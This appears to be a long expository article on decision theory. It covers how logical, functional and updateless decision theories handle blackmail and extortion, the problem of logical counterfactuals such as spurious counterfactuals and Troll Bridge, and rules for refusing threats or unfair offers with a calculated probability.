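The simpler defence of ignoring anyone whose behaviour depends on a prediction of one's policy can leave an agent worse off in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there also behaves this way. An agent who ignored the predictor's rule would take both boxes and, if the prediction was right, leave with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. *The Blackmail Equation* places the predictor in a better epistemic position than the agent, because the agent can't choose a plan such as "take both boxes if the predictor uses this rule, and one box otherwise".

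The same defence would leave the hitchhiker in the desert, because the driver rescues only people he expects to pay. It would also prevent cooperation with FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The table compares these cases with the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming accurate predictions.

| Who uses the rule | Agent's result if she complies | Agent's result if she ignores the rule | Cost to the other party of penalising her |
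|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor | Gets $1,000,000 | Gets $1,000 | None mentioned |
| Driver in the desert | Loses $1,000 | Dies | None |
| FairBot | Gets 2 | Gets 1 | None, since it would get 0 by cooperating |
| Cleverer player | Gets 0 | Loses 100 | 101, compared with mutual defection |

The LDT formula uses only the agent's own results, and in each row complying is better than ignoring the rule. Only the cleverer player is hurt by carrying out his own penalty. Under the strategic baseline, which is what the other side would do if ignored, the driver is making an offer and the cleverer player a threat.

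Newcomb's problem does not specify why the predictor uses his rule. Suppose he would like to give everyone the $1,000,000, and leaves the box empty for people he expects to take both only because he has found that this makes people take one. If he expected a certain agent to take both boxes whatever rule he used, he would fill the box for her anyway. Her best policy would then be to take both, for $1,001,000. The boxes and the predictor's rule are the same as before, so the right response to a rule can depend on why someone adopted it.

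The target's own resistance may depend on a rule that hurts her to enforce, so she needs a better defence than ignoring just the rules that hurt the other side to enforce. In the Ultimatum Game, a Responder who rejects low offers gives up money to penalise the Proposer. If Proposers ignored all penalties that also hurt the Responder, they would keep offering her $1, and she would keep rejecting it. The defence would have to treat the cleverer player's threat as illegitimate but not the Responder's refusal, although in both cases a player accepts a loss in response to what the other side does.

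### Slepnev's number game

The better predictor can also lose when nobody threatens anyone. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The UDT agent can perfectly simulate the human, who cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor.

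The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number she writes and adjust, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this. It can get $1 by writing 1, or nothing by writing any other number, so it writes 1. She doesn't try for 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and might as well write a number that left her with nothing too. Soares and Fallenstein find it "uncomfortable" that better prediction can harm an agent. They suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent almost gives her an "epistemic high ground".

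The post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the game to two players each writing a number from 0 to 3, where the numbers must add up to no more than 3. If each player writes either 1 or 2, a player who writes 1 always gets 1, and a player who writes 2 gets 2 unless the other also writes 2. Commenters pointed out that this is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One recalled that God would lose at Chicken, because he would foresee that a determined opponent would not swerve.

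The prediction does not have to be perfect. If the predictor is right with probability p, writing 2 is worth 2p on average and writing 1 is worth 1, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above one half. In the original game, suppose the human was certain to get $5 by writing 5, and would get nothing by writing 9 if the agent failed to foresee it. Writing 9 would then be better if the agent was right more than five-ninths of the time.

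The commenters disagreed about what gives the human her advantage. One view was that her reasoning works like a binding commitment, because once the agent knows she will write 9, it no longer has to consider that she might write less. A critic objected that she commits to nothing and simply makes a move. The critic added that she also predicts her opponent correctly, and that the agent loses because it only reacts. The reply was that her prediction is more limited, since she infers the agent's response from its reputation for accuracy and could not predict an arbitrary opponent.

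Another commenter compared her to a rock resting on a car's accelerator, which would also win at Chicken. Swerving is the right response to a rock, because it would stay where it was however UDT agents behaved. But the human writes 9 because of what she believes about UDT agents. If they were known to write 5 against people who reason this way, she would get nothing by writing 9. When the agent simulates her, it sees only the number 9, so her choice looks as fixed as the rock. As in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent wrongly holds fixed a choice that its opponent made because she expected the agent to treat it as fixed.

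One commenter asked why the agent doesn't change itself into one that always writes 9. The agent would gain if the human took this into account, but if she didn't, both would write 9 and get nothing, which is the danger when both sides commit themselves.

### Does LDT recommend refusal between equals?

In the cases so far, the extorter exploits the order of reasoning. Another argument covers the case where both parties follow timeless decision theory (TDT), an early version of LDT. Its conclusion is that TDT does not in general recommend rejecting blackmail.

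A countess who resolves never to pay is in effect making her own demand, that the baron leave her alone or they both lose 100. Whoever gives in loses 10 relative to getting their way. Suppose the theory recommended that she hold firm whatever the baron did. By the same reasoning, it would recommend that he threaten her whatever she did. He would then threaten, she would refuse, and each would get −100. According to this argument, the theory cannot recommend holding firm to everyone in such a position, because each would do better by giving in.

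This argument has a weakness because it needs the two positions to be the same. Two copies of a program must give the same output for the same input, but the baron and the countess face different choices. Holding out against a determined opponent leaves him 100 worse off than backing down would, and leaves her 90 worse off. Only he can decide whether the confrontation happens. If neither made any demand, they would get (0, 0), the outcome her refusal protects. That gives her a reason to call his demand a threat and hers a defence, but the reason comes from choosing (0, 0) as the baseline, not from the LDT formula.

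More seriously, the answer depends on whose policy we fix first. Suppose we fix the countess's policy and let the baron choose his best response. He threatens her if she would pay and stays silent if she wouldn't. Knowing this, she chooses to refuse, and they get (0, 0). Now suppose we fix the baron's policy first and let her respond. She pays if his policy is to threaten her regardless, so he chooses that policy, and they get (10, −10). In each calculation, the party whose policy is fixed first has the superior epistemic vantage, because that party chooses knowing how the other will respond. Nothing in LDT determines which calculation to use.

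The argument therefore shows that when both parties reason this way, LDT gives no definite recommendation about whether to pay, and that its success against simpler extorters does not extend to this case.

### The no-blackmail equilibrium

Arbital accepts that the formula fails against the cleverer player and treats this as a fault in the formula. It argues that, in the general spirit of LDT, the target should clearly refuse, or at least refuse often enough that the cleverer player expects to gain nothing. The hoped-for result is a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which capable agents make trades that benefit both sides and ignore threats that would harm both. Arbital also allows the target to accept mutual destruction with a calculated probability, high enough that the extorter expects to gain no more than his fair share.

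The programs for the baron and the countess showed that the same game can have one equilibrium in which the countess pays and another in which she doesn't. We lack a general principle of choice that leads capable agents to the equilibrium without extortion. Arbital describes deriving it "in a general way, within a system otherwise appealing" as an open problem.

That requirement rules out adding an instruction never to pay. Arbital describes an organisation run by publicly readable code, so anyone can see that it will never give in to blackmail. Its refusal is supposed to follow from the simple, general way it evaluates all its decisions. An added instruction would need its own definition of blackmail. If that definition were too broad, the organisation would also turn away Newcomb's predictor and the driver in the desert, and if it were too narrow, an extorter could phrase his demand to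 get round it.

A derivation would also have to define the extorter's fair share, and according to Arbital, a notion of fairness probably can't be derived from first principles. It would need a better account of logical counterfactuals too, because the target has to know how the extorter's rule would change if her procedure were different. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main open question for FDT.

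Arbital posed the problem of finding a general derivation of the no-blackmail equilibrium, and none seems to be known yet. Arbital's introduction to LDT still presents it as a better candidate than CDT for the principle of rational choice, partly because LDT agents tend to end up richer. The case of the cleverer player is an exception to this tendency, because the LDT agent gives in to a rule that would not have been worth using against a CDT agent.

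## Why there is no complete theory of logical counterfactuals

A target who refuses threats on principle has to work out what the extorter would have done if the target's algorithm had given a different output. In the examples so far, the answer came either from a graph that someone had drawn correctly or from a proof search that happened to succeed. A complete theory would give the answer for any algorithm in any situation.

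### What a theory would have to deliver

Suppose the countess's algorithm outputs "pay", and she wants to know what would be true if it output "refuse". The baron's simulation of her should then output "refuse" too, as should the same algorithm written in another programming language, but the sum of 6288 and 1048 should stay the same. It is harder to say whether the choice of a cousin who reasons much as she does should change. A theory has to settle all these cases, as well as whether the baron still makes his threat.

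Ordinary logic can't settle logical counterfactuals, because every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). If one can prove that the algorithm outputs "pay", then also assuming that it outputs "refuse" lets one derive that the baron stays silent, that he reveals the affair, and that 2 + 2 = 5. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such logically impossible suppositions "counterpossibles" and point out that some make intuitive sense. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, and that description would still seem right if someone proved that some of these problems are hard to solve. In purely formal terms, however, no consequence of a falsehood is more valid than any other. Soares and Fallenstein leave open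 whether a satisfactory general method exists.

### Graphs with logical nodes

FDT's graph has a single node for the output of the agent's algorithm, which works well for exact copies. If two identical agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, that node determines both moves, so changing it from "defect" to "cooperate" raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2.

Now suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To reach this answer, it needs a graph in which the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random factor. A method that only searched for copies of the algorithm would leave out the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent's move, because the opponent runs a different program. The agent would then treat the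 opponent's chance of cooperating as fixed and defect, as a CDT agent does.

That opponent's program refers to the agent's algorithm, but other people may predict the agent from a rough model that never mentions the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule for how much a change in the agent's output should change such a model's output. Even an exact copy of the algorithm may be hard to recognise if someone has written it in an unfamiliar language or deliberately obscured it.

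An extorter can profit if the target's graph is missing an arrow to his prediction. Suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail deploys the virus whenever he predicts payment, and he is right 80% of the time for both payers and refusers. A policy of paying then costs the target 0.8 × $100 million = $80 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs her 0.2 × $150 million = $30 million. Without the arrow, she treats the chance of the virus as fixed and pays, so the omission costs her $50 million on average. This loss follows from the FDT formula, but the idea that an extorter could hide the connection on purpose is only a conjecture, since nobody has specified how the target would build her graph.

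Even with a correct graph, an agent has to decide what to do with her observations. In a logical graph, unlike an ordinary causal graph, she can observe the effects of an act before choosing it. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the driver decides whether to rescue the hitchhiker by predicting what her algorithm will output, so her observation "I am in town" is downstream of a choice she has yet to make. *Operationalizing FDT*, an online attempt to define "do" for logical graphs, distinguishes cutting the arrows that lead into the agent's node from forgetting the observations downstream of it. An agent who only cuts the arrows keeps her money once she is in town, unless she has some further commitment to a policy. An extorter's letter is also downstream of the target's choice, so a target who cuts the arrows but keeps the letter fixed will pay him.

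### Searching for proofs

The proof search that refused in Retro Blackmail needs no graph, but it can fail on much simpler programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program called "const Low", which outputs Low whatever happens. The options High, Med and Low would lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone uses the proof search to ask which option would be best for this program, and the search happens to consider Med before High:

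1. The search starts with the best outcome, 3, and the option Med.
2. The program's code makes it easy to prove that it does not output Med.
3. A false statement implies anything, so there is a proof that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3.
4. The search returns Med, although Med is worth only 2 and High is worth 3.

Any option that a program provably does not take can cause this error. Soares and Fallenstein wonder what it means to ask what would happen if const Low "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

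The error could help an extorter if someone used the search to check a program that always refuses to pay. In Retro Blackmail, the search would begin with a loss of 0 and the policy Pay. Because the program provably never pays, the search would find a proof that paying costs nothing and report Pay as the best policy. An owner who acted on that result would replace a program that is safe from extortion with one that can be extorted.

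The search avoids this error when it evaluates the agent running it. If one could prove that the agent doesn't pay, the search could prove that paying leads to the best outcome. It would then return either Pay, contradicting the proof that the agent doesn't pay, or another policy that provably leads to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, if arithmetic is consistent, the agent gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

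But an agent that relies on proofs can't weigh small risks. Suppose the researcher always deploys the virus against payers, and against each refuser with a probability of one in a million. Refusing now costs $150 on average and paying costs $100 million, but there is no longer a proof that refusing leads to a loss of 0. By definition, the algorithm then moves on to a loss of $100 million, finds a proof that paying leads to it, and returns Pay. The researcher has gained $100 million by adding a random error that would cost him an average of $150 for each refuser he met.

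### Playing chicken with the universe

The order of the search also matters. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies a version by Slepnev in which the agent takes each action in turn, looks for a proof of what it leads to, and picks the action with the best proven result. In the standard example, the agent can take $5 or $10 and, with the wrong search order, takes $5. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, by which anyone who can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself.

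The same thing can happen in Retro Blackmail, where paying really leads to −100 and refusing to 0. Suppose the agent searches for proofs of what each action leads to, starting with −100 for paying and −150 for refusing, and knows that it searches in this order.

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent pays.
2. Then there is a proof that it does not refuse, and therefore a proof that refusing leads to −150, because a false statement implies anything.
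3. The agent looks for that result first, so it finds this proof and stops looking for other results of refusing.
4. It compares −100 with −150 and pays.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent pays, it does pay. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent therefore pays $100 million, although refusing would have cost it nothing. Its belief about refusing is a "spurious counterfactual", a statement that holds only because the agent never refuses. Benson-Tilsen's general theorem about such agents gives the same result, so an extorter who read this agent's code could be certain that it would pay. It is less clear how the extorter could get an agent to adopt such a search order.

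Nesov proposed a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before examining consequences, the agent checks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no such proof exists, because the agent would make its conclusion false. In the example, if the agent found a proof that it does not refuse, it would refuse before looking for any results of refusing, so the argument fails at the third step.

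Benson-Tilsen proved that if an agent of this kind knows only its actions and the possible outcomes, essentially the only search order that guarantees the best result is to start with the best possible outcome for every action. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, since a proof that the agent would not take an action would make that action look as good as possible. The proof assumes a fully known, deterministic world and an oracle that can tell whether any statement is provable. Benson-Tilsen still found the repair unattractive, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code.

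### Probabilities for logical facts

An agent that could assign probabilities to its possible outputs would not need a proof for everything. It could compare its expected utility given that its algorithm outputs "pay" with that given that it outputs "refuse". But if it can work out that it will pay, refusing has probability zero. The counterpart of Nesov's rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for such beliefs, this rule may only make the probability infinitesimal. The agent would then have to estimate the results of refusing from a case it considers almost impossible.

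Logical uncertainty offers a way around this, because an agent can be unsure of a mathematical fact, including its own output, until it has done the calculation. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a framework that treats beliefs as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that the framework aims for beliefs that are not easy to exploit through a series of bets, rather than beliefs that are impossible to exploit.

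*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* starts from two obstacles that Garrabrant identified for agents using this framework. The agents may reason badly about actions they do not take, and they have no working way to be updateless about calculations.

The trouble with untaken actions arises even in the choice between $5 and $10. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. The agent relies on the market's prices, so it takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the market cancels the bet, and the trader gets the money back and can make the same bet next time. Some markets that satisfy the definition of logical induction therefore lead the agent to take the $5 almost every time, even in the long run. Similarly, a target who always pays never tests the belief that refusing would ruin her.

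Making the agent try every action now and then solves the problem for the $5 and $10. In general it is dangerous, because some actions are disastrous even once, and it can teach the agent to pay extortionists. Suppose a target of Counterfactual Blackmail refuses at random 1% of the time, and the researcher can't foresee when. The researcher expects payment and deploys the virus every time, so she sees that she loses $150 million when she refuses and $100 million when she pays. She keeps paying, and he gains an average of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 150 = $97.5 million per round. She never observes what would happen if he expected her to refuse. If he could also predict the random refusals, he wouldn't deploy the virus on those occasions, and she would learn that refusing is better.

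### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can follow Nesov's rule and still derive a bad counterfactual. Abram Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. The troll is meant to punish agents who cross for a bad reason. If arithmetic is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, crossing is safe.

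The agent takes whichever action has the best provable result. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
3. The agent can prove that wading leads to 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10.
4. It has then proved two incompatible results for an action it takes, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
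5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
6. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.

The agent wades. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the choice to wade, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe.

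When the agent reasons with probabilities, its choice itself is wrong. This agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and otherwise picks the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-zero rule. By a similar argument, the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would therefore turn down a gain of 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, no matter how unlikely it thought an inconsistency was. Demski says that an agent using logical induction could cross safely many times and then stop once it found the argument, but he omits the proof.

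An extorter could copy the troll by demanding $100 million and threatening to do $150 million of damage only if the target refuses and arithmetic is inconsistent. If we replace crossing with refusing and wading with paying, a target who relies on proofs can use the same argument to prove that refusing leads to the damage. She therefore pays, although refusing would have led to no damage. The argument carries over exactly for this idealised target, but it is a conjecture that anyone could exploit a realistic agent this way.

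One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. In reply, Demski compared the choice to a chess move. A player can't dismiss a move as insane before working out where it leads, since it may look insane only because she has already decided against it. A target's reasoning could be circular in the same way if she paid because refusing looked mad, and it looked mad because she was sure she would pay.

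Demski calls the result a catch-22. Every version of Troll Bridge he describes relies on the agent using a form of Nesov's rule, but agents need that rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious counterfactuals, which are a much more common problem than Troll Bridge.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer it bets that guarantee it a loss. But Troll Bridge suggests that the agent should not calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional expectations. Demski therefore proposes keeping the two separate and requiring them to agree only in situations that actually arise.

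Suppose the agent separately estimates, as a counterfactual, that crossing is worth 10. Even if it had a proof that crossing leads to −10, it could keep this estimate and cross because of it, so its crossing would not show that arithmetic was inconsistent. The argument then fails at step 3, because the agent can cross without having proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10. Since the argument no longer proves that crossing leads to −10, the agent can also expect 10 conditional on crossing. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations then agree, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

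Demski had not yet found rules that would produce this agreement in general. He also says that none of his proposals covers problems that require updatelessness, such as counterfactual mugging. Refusing a threat that has already arrived also requires updatelessness, so the target of a threat would need more than his solution to Troll Bridge.

### How long to think before fixing a policy

Seeing a threat does not sway an updateless target, but she can still give in to an extorter's commitment that she discovers by calculation. The LDT agent does this against the cleverer player in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Logical updatelessness would address this by having her choose a policy as if she had not yet done certain calculations.

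The countess then has to decide how much to calculate before fixing her policy. Suppose she knows that a baron will approach her about the affair, but not which of two kinds he is. With probability s, he has a newspaper deal and will profit by revealing the affair unless she pays. Otherwise he would lose by revealing it, and will commit himself to doing so only if he expects her to discover the commitment and give in.

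- If she decides at once never to pay, the extorter leaves her alone, but the baron with the newspaper deal reveals the affair. She gets −100s on average.
- If she first works out what each baron will do, she finds that both will reveal the affair unless she pays. She pays in either case and gets −10.

Deciding early is better than thinking longer if s is below 10% and worse if s is above 10%. The ideal policy, paying the baron who has the newspaper deal and refusing the extorter, would give her −10s. To follow it, she has to use what she learns about the newspaper without letting what she learns about the commitment make her pay.

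Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this conflict between learning and strategic firmness is fundamental. He accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value according to its initial beliefs. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with bad early beliefs and would fail to coordinate more often. A defender could answer that good initial beliefs would allow for their own gaps, but Soto replies that those beliefs have to stop somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently. He has not proved these judgements about likely environments.

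It is also unclear what it means to ignore a calculation. Suppose some distant digit of π is odd, and the baron wants to predict what the countess would do if it were even. Telling a simulation of her that the digit is even isn't enough, because the simulation could calculate the digit and find the mistake. He would have to alter that calculation too, and there is no principled way to choose which parts of her reasoning to change. A coin toss doesn't cause this difficulty, because the simulated countess can't work out how the coin really landed.

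*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* suggests that a theory of logical counterfactuals could substitute for updatelessness. An agent that trusted the theory could ask what it would have achieved under another strategy, and give the answer at least as much weight as its own intuition. The timing problem would then depend on the problem of logical counterfactuals, which is still unsolved.

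### What *Understanding Trust* proves and conjectures

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would want to change how it makes decisions. They prove that an updateless agent choosing a whole policy never strictly prefers one that involves self-modification, if its results depend only on its behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore worth the same. Such an agent would gain nothing from the commitment devices that a CDT agent might spend resources on.

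The paper also proves a version for updateless agents that choose each action separately, but it needs stronger assumptions. One is that the agent rates its later choices at least as highly as it would if it already knew what they were. The paper presents these results as mathematical sketches.

Neither theorem shows that the agent can resist extortion. Against the cleverer player, an updateless agent surrenders and has no wish to be different.

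The theorems also ignore how much computation an agent needs and when it finishes. For agents that need time to work things out, Demski and colleagues offer conjectures based on a variant of counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a biased coin, and the agent has seen earlier tosses that help it estimate the bias. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, the predictor may give the agent $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the earlier tosses and pay.

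They would like agents to treat the results of calculations in the same way. The countess would then follow the ideal policy described above. She would use what she works out about the newspaper, because the baron takes that as given when he makes his prediction, but she would ignore his commitment if he decided on it by considering how she would respond to discovering it.

A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy based on them would be close to arbitrary. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's entire set of beliefs, but a statement listing them all is too large for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability yet. In unpublished work, Eisenstat has devised a modified form of logical induction to deal with the problem of size. Soto and Demski made an earlier attempt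 at updatelessness for calculations, but the 2025 paper calls the resulting version "not a very good" one, and the attempt produced no theorem about self-modification. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough to prove such a theorem.

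## Refusing with a calculated probability

A target who can't work out what an extorter would have done if her algorithm were different may still know how much he stands to gain. As a partial remedy, she can use this knowledge to refuse just often enough that threatening her isn't profitable, and pay the rest of the time. Yudkowsky suggested the idea informally for the Ultimatum Game, and Arbital extends it to extortion.

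### The rule in the Ultimatum Game

Suppose the Responder thinks an equal split of the $10 is fair. The online reference article *ultimatum game* explains why two simple policies serve her badly. If she accepts everything, a Proposer who predicts this will offer her less than $5. If she rejects everything below $5, a Proposer who honestly believes $4.99 is fair will offer that, and they will both get nothing.

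Yudkowsky's Responder accepts any offer of $5 or more. She accepts a lower offer with a probability that depends on how much the Proposer demands for himself. If he demands $6 and she accepts with probability p, he gets 6p dollars on average. A fair offer would have given him $5, so demanding $6 gains him nothing if p is at most 5/6. At exactly 5/6 he would have no reason to prefer the fair offer, so she accepts slightly less often than that. The limit is 5/7 for a demand of $7 and 5/9 for a demand of $9.

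Arbital gives a formula for the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5:

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

With an exponent of 1, the Proposer would average exactly $5 whatever he demanded. The extra 0.01 makes his average fall slightly as his demand rises.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
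| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

For the $4 offer, Arbital gives averages of $4.98 and $3.32. The one-cent differences come from rounding the probability to 83% before multiplying.

The rule cannot get the Responder more than a fixed threshold of $5 would. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about using the rule in practice, made this point and added that an optimistic Proposer might make a low offer and hope it is accepted. The rule's advantage over a threshold is that the two players lose less when the Proposer does make a low offer. The commenter also asked why the Responder shouldn't be greedier, for example by accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. Another reader replied that the Proposer would then do best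 by offering her two thirds of the money. But she would accept it only four times in nine, so she would average $2.96, compared with the $5 she could have had by asking for an equal split.

People in experiments reject low offers more often than Arbital's formula would. *Ultimatum game* gives one set of results in which Responders accepted $4 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A Proposer who offered $3 therefore averaged $3.15, compared with $4.98 under the formula. The article suggests that harsher rejection may make sense when some Responders are too forgiving. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which gives the Proposer $4.90 on average, but others accept it with 90% probability, which gives him $6.30. If he can't tell them apart and more than one in 14 are forgiving, offering $3 earns him more than $5 on average. The formula lowers the chance of acceptance only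 gradually as offers get worse, so it protects a Responder only if the Proposer knows that he is facing someone who uses it.

### What disagreement costs

Two players with slightly different ideas of fairness lose very little under this rule. If the Proposer thinks $4.99 is a fair offer, the Responder rejects it about once in 500 times, and together they lose an average of 2 cents. A fixed threshold would have cost them the whole $10. But the loss grows with the disagreement. If each thinks $9 is their own fair share, the Responder accepts the Proposer's offer of $1 only 11% of the time, and they lose about $8.90 on average.

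Neither player can gain by misreporting what they think is fair. A Proposer who inflates his fair share is rejected more often, and a Responder who lowers hers to $4 will be offered $4. The Proposer can protect himself in the same way against a Responder who accepts nothing below $9. If he offers her $9 no more than 5/9 of the time, and otherwise makes an offer she rejects, she averages no more than $5.

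The wasted money is necessary to create these incentives. According to *ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both be on the Pareto boundary and give the parties no incentive to lie about their utility functions. An outcome is on the Pareto boundary if no other feasible outcome would be better for one party without being worse for the other. In the Ultimatum Game, lying about what one considers fair corresponds to lying about one's utility function.

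The two aims conflict. If the players always split the difference between their claims, they waste nothing. But when the Responder says that $5 each is fair and the Proposer claims $7, he gets $6. He gains $1 by exaggerating, and she can win it back only by exaggerating too. Yudkowsky's rule removes this temptation by giving up the Pareto boundary. When the Proposer demands $6, he averages $4.99 and she averages $3.33, although both would do better if she always accepted $4. The rule is meant to stay as close to the boundary as it can while keeping the incentives stable.

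### From unfair demands to threats

In the Ultimatum Game, a rejected Proposer gets nothing. In other games he still gets something, and the calculation has to include it. Arbital considers a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two LDT agents, in which each gets $6 every three rounds if both always cooperate and $3 if both always defect. One agent thinks a fair split gives him $7, which would leave the other with $4. If she accepts his terms with probability p and otherwise always defects, he averages 7p + 3(1 − p), which is below $6 when p is below 3/4. Arbital uses 74%, which gives him $5.96 and her $3.74.

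In general, let x be what the other party gets if his demand succeeds, f what he would get from fair dealing, and b what he gets if she refuses. His demand gains him nothing if she accepts it with a probability below

(f − b)/(x − b).

The same formula applies to threats. The fair result for an extorter is what he would get by leaving the target alone. Compared with that result, he gains g if the target pays and loses c if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she pays with probability p, threatening her is worth pg − (1 − p)c to him, which is negative when p is below c/(g + c). For the baron, this limit is the 10/11 calculated earlier, so the countess can pay nine times out of ten and still give him no reason to threaten her.

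This helps most when a threat comes anyway. If the countess pays with 90% probability, a baron who threatens her regardless costs her 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average. At the limit of 10/11, the average would be 18.2. The table compares her policies, assuming that a baron who responds to incentives foresees which policy she has.

| Countess's policy | Baron responds to incentives | Baron threatens regardless | Better than always paying if the share who threaten regardless is |
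|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −10 | −10 | |
| Pay with 90% probability | 0 | −19 | Below 53% |
| Never pay | 0 | −100 | Below 10% |

In Mechanical Blackmail, always refusing beats always paying only if the extorter's error rate is below 0.1%. The calculated policy is to refuse with a probability slightly above 1 in 1,001. A target who follows it loses about $2,000 on average if the extorter threatens her by mistake, so it beats always paying as long as he makes that mistake less than half the time.

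The policy also weakens Schwarz's objection about the person who could avoid ruin by paying $1. If the blackmailer would lose as much as she would, she needs to refuse only about one such demand in a million. But when she does refuse, she still accepts ruin to save $1, and Schwarz's objection applies to that act as much as before.

Threats are harder to deal with when the extorter loses little by carrying them out. If the baron would lose only 1 by revealing the affair, the limit falls to 1/11. If he threatened the countess regardless, she would then lose about 92 on average, almost as much as if she never paid.

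### The cleverer player again

Arbital proposes the same remedy for the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the cleverer player nukes anyone who does not cooperate unconditionally. If the two would otherwise both defect, the threat is worthwhile only if the LDT agent surrenders more than about 98% of the time, so the agent should surrender less often than that. If they would otherwise both cooperate, the limit rises to 102/103, or about 99%, because the threatener has more to lose.

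Refusing 2% of the time loses the agent an average of $2 only if he responds to what the agent actually does. His program checks the agent's policy, and surrendering 98% of the time is not unconditional cooperation. If the program reads that probability, it nukes the agent every time, and the agent loses $100. The LDT formula treats his program as fixed, so it still selects unconditional surrender. Calculated refusal would have to come from some other principle.

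### What the target has to know

The countess can calculate her limit only if she knows the baron's payoffs. Suppose she pays with 90% probability because she believes he would lose 100 by exposing her, when he would really lose 50. He then gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average by threatening her. An extorter therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out his threat would hurt him. A target who knows nothing about the extorter's payoffs can be sure that threatening her is unprofitable only if she never pays.

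Ordinary bargaining has the same weakness. *ultimatum game* gives the example of a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. If they both know these figures and think the gain should be split equally, the price should be $6,500. But if the buyer convinces the owner that the car is worth only $6,000 to him, $5,500 will look fair to her and she will accept it. He gains $2,500 instead of $1,500, and the rule never leads her to refuse.

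Random refusal also works only if the extorter cannot foresee the choice. If the baron knows in advance whether the countess will pay this time, he threatens her only when she will pay. If she pays 90% of the time, he gains an average of 9 per opportunity and never has to reveal anything. This is a serious limitation when the extorter can run a copy of the target's program, unless the program uses a source of randomness that the copy lacks.

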